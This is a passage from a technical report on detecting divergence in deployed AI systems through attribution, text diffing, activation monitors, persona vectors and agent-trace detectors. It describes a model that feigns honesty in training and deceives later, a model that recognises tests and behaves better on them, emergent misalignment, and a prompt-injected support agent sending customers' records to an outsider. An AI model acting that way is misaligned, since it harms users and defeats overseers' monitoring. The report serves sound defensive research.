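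An operator can divide other quantities in the same way. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) divides a drop in a model's performance among the parts of its data that might have shifted. A part gets zero if it did not shift or if its shift did not affect performance. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) divides the change in a model's predictions among its features by simulating cases in which only some of them have shifted.

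### SHAP on a score or a classifier

A real detector needs a value for every feature, so it cannot simply leave one out. SHAP, the standard software for computing Shapley values, fills the gap from a set of reference cases. For a ticket $x$, the usual version keeps the ticket's own values for the features in $S$, borrows the rest from each of $K$ reference tickets $r_k$ in turn, and averages the detector's scores $f$:

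$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\; r_{k,\,N\setminus S}\bigr).$$

With spring tickets as the reference, the Shapley values explain why a June ticket scores higher than the average spring ticket. Averaging these values over all June tickets shows which features drive the overall deviation.

The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature. The 272 features in the coding-agent study have more than $10^{81}$ subsets, so SHAP usually estimates its values from a sample of them. For some detectors, including those built from decision trees, SHAP can compute exact values quickly.

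SHAP can also explain a classifier that separates old behaviour from new. The operator labels each ticket "spring" or "June", trains a classifier on some of them, and tests it on the others. If it does better than chance, something about the tickets has changed, and SHAP shows which features the classifier used to tell the two periods apart. Such a classifier can pick up combinations of features that nobody thought to monitor. But one trivial change can hide the rest. If a new model version starts every reply with "Hello", the classifier can identify the period from that alone, and SHAP may give the extra reads almost no credit. The operator then has to remove the greeting and train the classifier again.

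There seems to be no published test of this approach on language models. In the closest work, *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) applies Shapley values directly to a measure of the difference between two sets of predictions, and divides it among the features and the individual data points.

### How often attribution finds the right feature

Testing an attribution requires cases where the right answer is known. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) used recordings from a small working water treatment plant during attacks in which the targeted pumps, valves and sensors were known. Its detector, a neural network, read ten seconds of data at a time from 44 devices.

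Ordinary SHAP treats each of the 690 numbers in such a window as a separate feature, and the user then adds up the SHAP values for each device. ShaTS groups all the readings from one device before it computes anything. Of the 21 attacks the detector caught, ShaTS ranked an attacked device first in 14 and SHAP in 6. ShaTS identified the correct stage of the plant, out of six, in 19 attacks and SHAP in 8. SHAP tended to spread the attribution across many devices. In one attack, ShaTS assigned 92% of the attribution to the attacked sensor, while SHAP assigned it 18%.

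Some of this gap may come from sampling. SHAP estimated its 690 values from 3,428 subsets, while ShaTS used about 880 subsets for each of only 44 values. Even so, making better estimates practical is a real advantage of grouping. Grouping would also suit an agent's traces, where one tool can produce separate features for the number, timing and cost of its calls.

Another option is to build the attribution into the detector, as Diop (2026) does in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*. Diop's detector, WAND, tries many weighted combinations of features and scores a case by how far it stands out in them. The weights in the combinations where the case stands out most indicate which features are responsible. This requires no extra runs of the detector, while SHAP needed 9,745 per case.

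Diop tested the attributions on artificial data with 50 to 200 features, altering three or six of them in each abnormal case. The table shows the chance that each method ranked an altered feature above an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the detector's scores around the case being explained.

| Method | Features shifted separately | Correlations broken |
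|---|---|---|
| WAND (two versions) | 0.98–0.99 | 0.66–0.68 |
| SHAP | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.50 |

In the cases with broken correlations, each feature stayed close to its normal range but the combination was unusual. For the support agent, this could be a ticket with many reads and a very short reply, if reads and reply length normally rise together. WAND still detected such cases well, with an AUROC of 0.91, but no method was good at naming the features responsible. This is partly because there is no clear answer. The number of reads doesn't match the reply length, and either could be the abnormal one.

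### When two methods disagree

*Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) compares SHAP with a logic-based method, VoTE-XAI, on 268 correct alerts about attacks on mobile networks. VoTE-XAI looks for a set of feature values that guarantees the alert whatever values the other features take, and drops any value the guarantee doesn't need. On a dataset with 92 features, its explanations contained 6 to 15 features, while 20 to 25 features had positive SHAP values.

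VoTE-XAI and SHAP often identified different features as important. For one type of network scan, the total number of bytes appeared in 92% of VoTE-XAI's logic-based explanations, but its average SHAP value was about zero. VoTE-XAI's explanations did include all of the features that SHAP ranked highest.

SHAP and logic-based explanations can differ and both be right, because they describe different things. Suppose a detector raises an alert (a score of 1) when the support agent reads more than five records for a private customer, and gives 0 otherwise. In the reference data, 99% of tickets come from private customers and none has more than five reads. For a private customer's ticket with six reads, SHAP gives 0.995 to the number of reads and 0.005 to the customer type, because replacing the customer type with that of another ticket almost never cancels the alert. A logic-based explanation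 has to include both features, because six reads alone do not guarantee an alert. SHAP is more useful for deciding where to look first, and the logic-based explanation for working out exactly when the detector will raise an alert.

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani argue that several features that only VoTE-XAI picked out match known signs of the attacks. This is some evidence for VoTE-XAI, but both methods explain the detector rather than the attack. If the detector relies on an accidental feature of its training data, an accurate explanation will include that feature.

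### Correlated features and the choice of reference

SHAP usually borrows values as if features were independent, but the features of an agent's behaviour rarely are. It may combine 40 tool calls from one ticket with 200 tokens from another. No real ticket has that combination, so the detector's score for it may be meaningless. The alternative is to fill in values that are plausible given the known ones, but this changes what the attribution means.

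Let a detector's score be $ax_1 + bx_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two features measured in standard deviations from normal. If the features are independent, the Shapley value of the first is $ax_1$. If they follow bell curves with a correlation of $\rho$, and plausible values fill the gaps, it becomes

$$\varphi_1 = ax_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(bx_1 - ax_2).$$

Suppose the score is just the number of tool calls ($a = 1$, $b = 0$), which has a correlation of 0.8 with the number of tokens. On a day when both are 3 standard deviations above normal, independent borrowing gives all 3 points to tool calls. Filling in plausible values gives 1.8 points to tool calls and 1.2 to tokens, although the detector doesn't use tokens. Tokens get credit because a high token count predicts many tool calls. An operator who wants to know what the detector responds to should borrow values independently. Treating the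 two features as one group avoids having to divide the credit between them.

Taking correlation into account can also reveal changes that tests on one feature at a time miss. In an example from *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), two features keep their individual distributions but the relationship between them changes. This changes the Shapley values, as the formula above implies.

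The choice of reference cases can matter just as much. For the support agent, a billing dispute has an unusual number of reads compared with all spring tickets, but a normal number compared with earlier disputes. In the water plant study, attacks made up 12% of the reference set. An operator who wants to know what has changed since spring should use only spring data.

When the model has changed, the old model should be part of the reference. Ciaperoni and colleagues trained a small language model on bad medical advice, which made it recommend urgent care less often. They then measured how strongly each word of a prompt influenced the answer. In one prompt, "headache" had the most influence on the new model's answer, but the word whose influence had grown most since the old model was "mild", in three separate training runs. "Mild" is a better clue to what changed, because the training had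 taught the model to play down symptoms.

### Telling a failure from a harmless change

Attribution might also help distinguish a failure from a harmless change of conditions. Wojak-Strzelecka, Bobek and colleagues (2024) tried this on simulated data from a steel mill in *Towards Differentiating Between Failures and Domain Shifts in Industrial Data Streams*. The mill made one main product, switched to three others in turn, and had a bearing failure while making one of them. Standard anomaly detectors trained on the main product flagged both the failure and the new products.

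The method looks for points where the data change. It detected all four changes, 10 to 50 readings after they occurred. After each change, it retrains a model that detects abnormal readings and uses SHAP to track which features the model relies on. An expert had named electric current and torque as the best signs of a worn bearing. During the failure, the typical SHAP values of both shifted clearly on the affected part of the mill. They did not shift this way when the product changed.

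This result is encouraging, but it comes from one simulated failure. The retraining also needs some labelled readings from each new period. About 77% of readings during the failure were abnormal, compared with 6% to 13% for the new products, so the labels alone might have been enough to detect the failure. When Wojak-Strzelecka and colleagues replaced the human observer with an automatic alarm on the SHAP values, the alarm also flagged two parts of the mill that were probably fine. They leave the final decision to a person, and the method doesn't identify the root cause.

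The 5G study contains a similar hint. In one dataset, the detector raised 37 false alarms, and the explanations for these mostly involved the size and shape of the traffic. Explanations for real attacks also included details of how the connection was set up. An analyst could use this difference to decide which alerts to check first.

Most of the evidence on attribution comes from sensors and networks like these, not from language models. A steel mill has a fixed list of things to measure, but for a language model someone has to decide which properties of the text to turn into features. Attribution can only identify features from that chosen set.

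### Describing differences in words

Alternatively, a language model can read both sets of outputs and propose how they differ. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 propose differences and a second model check each proposal against individual texts. GPT-3 tended to make proposals that were hard to check, such as that one group was more positive while the other was ungrammatical. This example combines two claims, and part of it describes a whole group rather than a single text.

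In a follow-up, *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 rewrite comparative proposals such as "more likely to include slang" as "includes slang", which a checker can judge for a single text. They also trained a classifier to separate the two groups and showed GPT-3 the most distinctive texts, since random samples from similar groups may not reveal the difference.

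*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) used this approach to compare two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A language model listed differences between the two versions' answers to 1,000 real user prompts, and the method grouped similar differences and summarised each group in a sentence. A judge model then checked the sentences on 500 other prompts. One difference was that the newer version used more tables. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of its answers and 0.7% of the older version's. An operator can add a description this specific to the monitor as an ordinary feature.

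Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) use a stricter check in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They sort prompts into groups by topic and give the same prompts to both versions of a model. One language model is given 20 pairs of answers from a group and proposes a difference between the versions. Another is given that proposal and a new answer, without being told which version wrote it, and rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits each side of the proposed difference. The proposal passes if the ratings separate the versions better than chance. A correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of false discoveries among passing proposals to 5%.

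They applied this to three altered models, making one proposal per topic group. The table gives the average number that passed over three runs.

| Change to the model | Personality and values (135 groups) | People and social groups (50 groups) | Common misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

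The edited model shows why descriptions can be valuable. A standard yes-or-no personality test found almost no change, but the descriptions revealed that the model kept drifting to the topic of Albanian, Belarusian and Soviet politics and often presented entertainers as politicians. One of the ten edits was about Tirana, the capital of Albania, but probably nobody would have chosen "mentions Albania" as a feature in advance.

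At about $0.09 each, the 200 proposals cost around $18, which is affordable after an alert but too expensive to repeat every hour. A proposal can also pass when the difference is slight. For the unlearned model, passing proposals separated the versions with an average AUROC of only 0.59. Proposals often combine several differences in one long sentence, and Pope and colleagues stress that passing the test does not mean that every part of the sentence is true, nor does it establish a cause.

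### Testing an explanation

The most direct test is to plant a known change and check whether it appears in the explanation. Pope and colleagues told a model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They ran this comparison four times for each persona. In all 144 runs, at least one of the descriptions that passed matched the planted persona, and on average 65% of the topic groups produced a match. This was a fairly easy test because they chose personas that show clearly in writing.

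Kempf and colleagues had mixed results with changes planted by training. In a model trained to give risky financial advice, their method found the harmful advice. The description applied to only 3.4% of the held-out prompts, but it pointed to the right model every time. In a model trained to assume that the user is a woman, the method missed the assumption and found only side effects, such as shorter answers. The model had never expressed the assumption in its answers to those prompts. An operator should therefore test a method on planted changes as subtle as the ones it worries about, using prompts that give those changes a chance to appear. It should also use the method to compare two batches of answers from the same version, and a sound method should find almost nothing.

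Another test is to return the feature named in the explanation to a normal value and see whether the deviation disappears. On 33 real datasets, Diop reset the features ranked highest in each explanation to their median values and measured how quickly the anomaly score fell. Diop then started from the median values, restored the features' original values and measured how quickly the score rose again. On a combined scale from −1 to 1, WAND's explanations scored about 0.6, SHAP's 0.52 and LIME's 0.34, while choosing features at random scored about 0. The random comparison is needed because resetting enough features will bring any anomaly score back to normal.

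The score may not fall by exactly the feature's Shapley value. In the earlier example with a score of 9, records read has a Shapley value of 6, but restoring it lowers the score by 8 because the extra points for the combination also disappear.

Editing recorded numbers in this way tests whether the explanation fits the score. Testing the cause of the behaviour requires reversing the suspected cause in the system itself. Ciaperoni and colleagues did this with their medical model. It recommended urgent care 29% of the time before it was trained on bad advice, and that rate then fell by 9 to 29 percentage points (95% interval). As a control, they trained another copy in the same way on correct advice. Its rate did not change significantly, which suggests that the bad advice caused the drop, rather than the additional training. They also put the original model's internal state into one late layer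 of the model trained on bad advice while it wrote its answers, which raised the rate by 11.8 points. Doing the same in an early layer had no significant effect.

The support agent's operator can run a simpler version of this test, without access to the model's internals, by replaying the June tickets in a test copy of the system that still uses the old database format. If the agent goes back to reading three records per ticket, the database change is the likely cause. If it still reads six, the operator can restore the old instructions and then the old model version, if the provider still offers it.

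## Looking for divergence in a model's internal activity

The methods so far use what a model writes or does. Whoever runs the model can also record its activations, the numbers it computes between reading the input and choosing the next token. A language model processes text in layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each produces a list of about 4,000 numbers for every token. The next layer turns these lists into new ones. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's list for the latest token.

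Activations may reveal a change before the answers do, because different activations can lead to the same answer. For example, a simplified model might refuse any request whose internal danger score is above 5. If a request scored 9 in April and 6 in June, the model would refuse both times and a test of its answers would show no change, but its margin would have shrunk from 4 points to 1. If the probabilities of a model's answers to identical inputs change, some of the numbers used to compute them must have changed too, but it is hard to know which ones to monitor.

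### Distance from normal activations

The simplest detector treats activations like any other set of measurements.

1. Run the model on inputs that the operator trusts, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Compute the mean of each activation, and the covariance matrix, which holds the spread of each activation and how each pair varies together.
3. For a new input, measure how far its activations lie from the mean, allowing for the normal spread.
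4. Raise an alarm if the distance is greater than, say, 99% of those for trusted inputs that the operator left out of step 2.

The usual measure in step 3 is the Mahalanobis distance, which *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses as an anomaly score. If $x$ is the new list of numbers, $\mu$ the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, then

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}.$$

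For a single activation, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For several activations, it also accounts for the correlations between them. Suppose two activations each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If an input puts both 2 above their means, its distance is 2.1. If it puts one 2 above and the other 2 below, the distance is 6.3, because the two activations normally rise and fall together.

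A list of 4,096 activations has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million different entries, far too many to estimate from a few hundred trusted inputs. Operators can instead measure the distance only along the directions in which the trusted activations vary most.

A more basic weakness is that the distance measures how unfamiliar an input is, not whether the model is misbehaving. If the support agent's baseline contains only English tickets, the first Portuguese ticket will probably score high even if the agent handles it perfectly, because activations reflect a text's language, topic and style, and the detector counts differences in all of these. It can also miss misbehaviour on a ticket that looks ordinary.

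### Asking whether the reason was the usual one

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to avoid both errors by checking whether the model produced an output for the usual reason. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research non-profit, set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Its example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show. In all the trusted examples, the cameras show a diamond in a vault because the diamond is there. On a new input, the model again predicts that the cameras will show the diamond, but this time because a robber will tamper with them.

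ARC proposes to explain how the model's internal workings lead it to predict the diamond in the trusted examples, and then to check whether the same explanation accounts for the new prediction. In general, if $f(x)$ is some property of the output, ARC wants to know how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ follows from whatever normally makes $f$ vary. For the support agent, $f$ could be the number of records read. If the agent normally looks up every customer a ticket mentions, this explains six reads on a ticket that mentions six customers, even if such tickets are rare, but not six reads on a ticket that mentions one.

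ARC admitted that it had no adequate definition of an explanation, and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for the relevant behaviour would be impossible. Another obstacle is that a strict detector would raise an alarm even when a new reason is harmless, for example when the diamond stays safe because the owner has installed a stronger door that was not in the examples.

ARC hopes to catch a model that answers honestly during training only because honesty serves a hidden goal, and that starts to deceive people once it is in use. A looser detector might accept the deception as normal, because the model arguably acts for the same reason throughout, to serve its goal. ARC relies on the finer distinction that the answers depend on the model's beliefs during training and on its strategy later. Nobody has shown that a detector could make this distinction. In a more recent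 plan, ARC would detect structure as training adds it to a model and use that structure to estimate how the model will behave.

Researchers have also tested cruder detectors that skip the explanation and only look for unusual activity inside the model. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four names from the first group. The test used hard questions with new names from both groups. The table gives the average AUROC over the detectors for some of the tasks.

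| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked on every model and task. Averaged over tasks, the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. Trying several detectors wouldn't have helped much, because those that used activations gave largely the same results (correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between pairs). The best detector that could also use a batch of unlabelled test questions reached 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. An operator would therefore find it easier to recognise a kind of anomaly that has already occurred many times than to catch the first case.

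On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance worked about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer (0.83) as when it gave a wrong one (0.79), which is encouraging for ARC's idea. It was detecting something other than the answer, which could be the faulty reasoning or merely the model's internal record of which group the name belonged to. An earlier version of the test with only two names was easier for most tasks, probably because detectors could rely on the absence of the familiar name.

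### Persona vectors

An operator worried about a specific change can monitor a single direction in the model's activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. A persona vector is a direction that corresponds to a character trait, such as flattery. Later studies extract these vectors roughly as follows.

1. Write instructions that encourage the trait and others that encourage its opposite. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses five wordings for each.
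2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Ask a second model to rate how strongly each answer shows the trait, and keep only clear cases. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) requires at least 50 out of 100 for one group and less than 50 for the other.
4. Average the activations over each group's answers, and subtract one average from the other.

Dividing the result by its length gives a direction $d$. An operator monitors the trait by computing the projection $h \cdot d$ of new activations $h$ onto $d$. If a model had only two activations, they might average $(4, 3)$ for flattering answers and $(1, -1)$ for candid ones. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $d$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Flattering answers project to 4.8 on average and candid ones to −0.2. A new answer at $(2, 2)$ projects to 2.8, which is 60% of the way from candid to flattering. The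 operator can track this number through a conversation or compare it between versions of the model.

Comparing versions of a model along a direction makes sense only if the direction represents the same trait in each version. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that it largely does. A direction extracted early in training still strengthened the same trait when added to the finished model's activations.

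*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applies a related direction to conversations. The direction is a model's average activations when it answers as itself minus its average activations when it plays characters such as a ghost or a pirate. The researchers had another model play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three models they tested stayed close to their usual character when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

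The user's latest message predicted much of the model's position ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77) but little of the change since its previous answer (0.10). The drift is therefore mostly a response to that message. A new conversation would presumably start near the usual character again, so the model deviates within a conversation but does not lastingly diverge.

Deviation from a model's usual character can still predict harmful behaviour. Lu and colleagues opened 2,750 conversations by asking the model to play a role, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further the opening had moved the model from its usual character, the more often it went along with the requests, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation. Some of the remaining variation depends on the role. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the usual character, but the demon gave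 more harmful answers. Keeping the projection onto this direction above a normal minimum cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without reducing the models' abilities, so the direction seems to influence behaviour as well as predict it.

### Following a model through fine-tuning

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, a problem researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to detect it from activations in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning each model, they extracted directions in its activations for seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and flattery. Every ten training steps, they saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model), ran 115 neutral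 prompts through it and recorded how far the average activations had moved along each direction.

The researchers fitted a regression to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers, using runs where they had measured the real rate. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. They then tested several monitors on 468 checkpoints from new datasets.

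| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One persona vector, for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Total movement in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The first monitor does better partly because it uses a more flexible regression. With the simpler regression used for the persona vector, its seven directions missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones. The choice of directions also mattered, since directions for seven unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints even with the flexible regression.

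A control experiment shows that a large internal change does not necessarily indicate harm. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned some copies of each model on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports, and others on sensible answers to the same questions. In Llama, training on the sensible answers moved the activations 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones, yet almost none of the resulting model's answers were misaligned. The seven-trait monitor distinguished the two cases well, flagging 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missing 6.2% of dangerous ones across all four models.

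The calibration doesn't transfer well to other models. On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint until the researchers refitted it with data from that model, which reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began.

### Comparing two versions without choosing a trait

Persona vectors detect only the traits researchers thought to look for, but a sparse autoencoder can suggest others. It is a second neural network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is an internal feature, which researchers interpret by reading the texts that activate it most. To compare two versions of a model, they look for features whose average activity has changed.

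Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning at OpenAI. After fine-tuning on incorrect car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The researchers ranked 2.1 million internal features by how much their activity had risen, then tested the top 1,000 by adding each to the original model's activations. The feature that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly was normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The increase in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

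The case is favourable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was and had prompts that brought it out. When they ranked internal features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100. An investigator who didn't know what to look for might have found it by reading the list, though nobody tested this.

A crosscoder compares two models more directly by learning a single dictionary for both. Each internal feature gets one direction in model A, $d^A$, and another in model B, $d^B$. The ratio

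$$R = \frac{\lVert d^A\rVert}{\lVert d^A\rVert + \lVert d^B\rVert}$$

is about 0.5 for a concept that both models share and close to 1 for one found only in A. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) warns that a crosscoder can report a concept as new when the old model merely represents it by a different combination of internal features. Newer designs reserve part of the dictionary for differences. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) found an internal feature responsible for the planted behaviour in all ten of its test models, while an earlier design succeeded on six.

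The two models can even have different architectures. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen with Meta's Llama and found an internal feature, present only in Qwen, that controls censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. They suggest such a comparison could have caught the flattery in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o before release. This is plausible but untested.

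Anthropic has compared checkpoints of a commercial model in this way. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article on the news site Transformer, reports that internal features linked to artificial, test-like situations grew stronger during training. When researchers suppressed these features, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested less often and in some cases misbehaved more. A model that recognises a monitor's fixed test prompts may therefore behave better on them than it does with users.

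### Does the internal change come first?

During fine-tuning, a model's internal activity and behaviour usually change together. In 24 dangerous runs, Nghiem and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm at the same checkpoint that misalignment passed 6% in 16 runs, earlier in four and later in four. The average lead was a negligible 0.4 training steps. All five of the monitor's false positives came from runs that later became dangerous, so they could generously be counted as early warnings.

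In the OpenAI study, an internal measure responded to a smaller share of bad training data than a behavioural test did. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment test detected no misaligned answers. Those appeared only in models trained with 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. Because these were separate models trained on different mixtures, the result doesn't show that the feature would rise before misaligned answers appeared in a single training run. An alarm at 5% would also have flagged models that passed the misalignment test.

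The clearest example of an internal change preceding a change in behaviour comes from very small models learning a harmless skill. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 such models until they could continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. An internal component that attends to the previous token formed a median of 975 steps before the skill appeared, about 85% of the way through the training needed to learn it. A rule based on the training loss gave only 50 steps' warning.

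Howe then designed an artificial language in which looking at the previous token was useful in itself. In this language, the internal sign raised a false alarm in all ten models that could never learn the skill. Also requiring an early sign in the model's behaviour removed the false alarms and still gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Both rules depend on knowing in advance which component the skill needs, and nobody knows this for most kinds of misbehaviour.

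Behaviour can also change while the chosen internal measure stays flat. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), training raised a model's first-try accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3%, but a probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) detected errors in its reasoning equally well at all 13 checkpoints. The same method did find a change at the output.

Warnings within a single answer look more practical. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict when a model is about to get stuck repeating itself. They set the threshold to allow false alarms on 5% of normal answers. On two of three models, the first alarm came before most of the loops, with a median lead of 137 to 232 tokens. On the third, it usually came too late. An internal monitor's AUROC gives little idea of how early its alarms come. In one model, AUROC was above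 0.96 at every layer, but probes at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the tokens just before a loop as probes at the worst layer.

### Who can use these methods

All these methods need access to activations, so in practice only developers and those who host an open-weight model can use them. Customers of a closed endpoint can't, and have to rely on monitors that analyse only text. Wang, who built the Compass monitor, notes this limitation of persona vectors. A company that rents an open-weight model through an endpoint can download a copy and study that. But the results apply to the endpoint only if the provider runs the same weights, and Gao and colleagues' audit suggests that some providers don't.

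For those who have access, the methods require very different amounts of work. A simple probe or a persona vector uses numbers that the model already computes, so it can run on every request. The seven-trait monitor needs only 115 prompts per checkpoint, but first someone has to produce and grade a set of fine-tuning runs, some of them dangerous. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations, which makes more sense for a new release than for a daily check.

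## Detecting divergence in agents that use tools

The support agent's extra reads in June showed up in a single count from its traces, which a company can record without access to the model's activations. Other problems are harder to detect because an agent can misbehave while making a normal number of calls to its usual tools.

An agent that uses tools may diverge because an attacker has hijacked it through prompt injection. It can also drift without an attacker, for example by repeating a step that keeps failing or by gradually widening its task. Researchers use nearly the same name for both problems. *Agent Drift* (2026) covers gradual, unintended degradation and reports a median onset of 73 interactions, though only in a simulation. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides a collection of traces from hijacked agents.

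A hijack may affect one session in a thousand and end with that session. Drift from a new model or a cluttered memory can affect every session, so it is more likely to cause lasting divergence.

### From a trace to a detector's input

Suppose a ticket about a lost parcel contains a hidden instruction to send two other customers' records to an outside address, and the agent follows it. The normal trace has five calls, from finding the customer to closing the ticket. The hijacked trace has eight because, after reading the first customer's record, the agent reads the other two and sends a message to the outside address.

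*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) compares detectors that use several kinds of input. These inputs would describe the two traces as follows.

| Input | Normal trace | Hijacked trace |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of tools called | Each tool once | Three record reads, two messages |
| Features that name no tool | 5 calls, 5 different tools, no immediate repeats | 8 calls, 5 different tools, 2 immediate repeats |
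| Order of calls | Record, order, message | Record, record, record, message, order, message |
| Embedded steps | A message to the customer about a parcel | Also a message to a stranger about other customers |

Counts of calls to each tool are simple, but they ignore order and are uninformative for a tool that the detector has never seen. Features that don't refer to specific tools still work when the tools change. Abbasi and colleagues use ten: the number of calls, the number of different tools, their ratio, the number of immediate repeats, the number and share of calls whose tool name contains a word such as "send" or "delete", and the average and maximum of both the number of arguments and the length of the tool's result. Because these features are so general, they barely distinguish reading three customer records from reading three help pages.

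A detector can learn the order of tool calls with a neural network that reads them one at a time, or with a state machine, which records the states a run passes through. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) replays coding agents' runs through a state machine and raises an alarm when a run keeps cycling through the same states. The failures it tested on did not involve an attacker. At a strict threshold, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11% of failures. A looser threshold caught 85% with a precision of 86%. Most of the runs failed, however, so flagging every run would also have had high precision. A version of the monitor with a precision of 85.9% was only 1.02 times as precise as flagging every run.

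To embed a step, the operator writes it as text, including the arguments and the result, and runs the text through an embedding model. Embedded steps are the only input in the table that distinguishes a message to the customer from a message to a stranger. The detector may still need data on who counts as a stranger, so *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) adds features that show whether a step's recipient is among the user's known contacts.

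### Learning from normal traces

Some detectors learn only what normal traces look like, so they need no examples of attacks. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds rules for an agent that directs patients to hospital departments.

1. Work out from normal traces which tools come before which. The agent first looks up symptoms, then analyses them, then consults one or more departments. The departments share a level because the agent may consult them in any order.
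2. Cut each trace into short units, such as "look up symptoms, analyse them, consult orthopaedics".
3. Have a language model summarise when each unit occurs. For example, knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
4. Flag a new trace if it contains a unit that never occurred before, or if a familiar unit occurs under the wrong conditions, such as foot pain leading to the ear, nose and throat department.

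With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis reached an F1 score of 0.97 on this agent and 0.93 on one that handles purchase requests. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to judge the traces directly gave 0.85 and 0.84. With a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, TraceAegis reached only 0.81 and 0.74. In a technology company's own security exercise, it caught 132 of 140 manipulated sequences of calls.

An alert from TraceAegis means the agent left its normal workflow, which can happen without an attacker. Its definition of an anomaly includes non-malicious faults, such as a tool that assigns a cough to psychiatry. A legitimate new workflow would also cause alerts until the operator added it to the normal traces.

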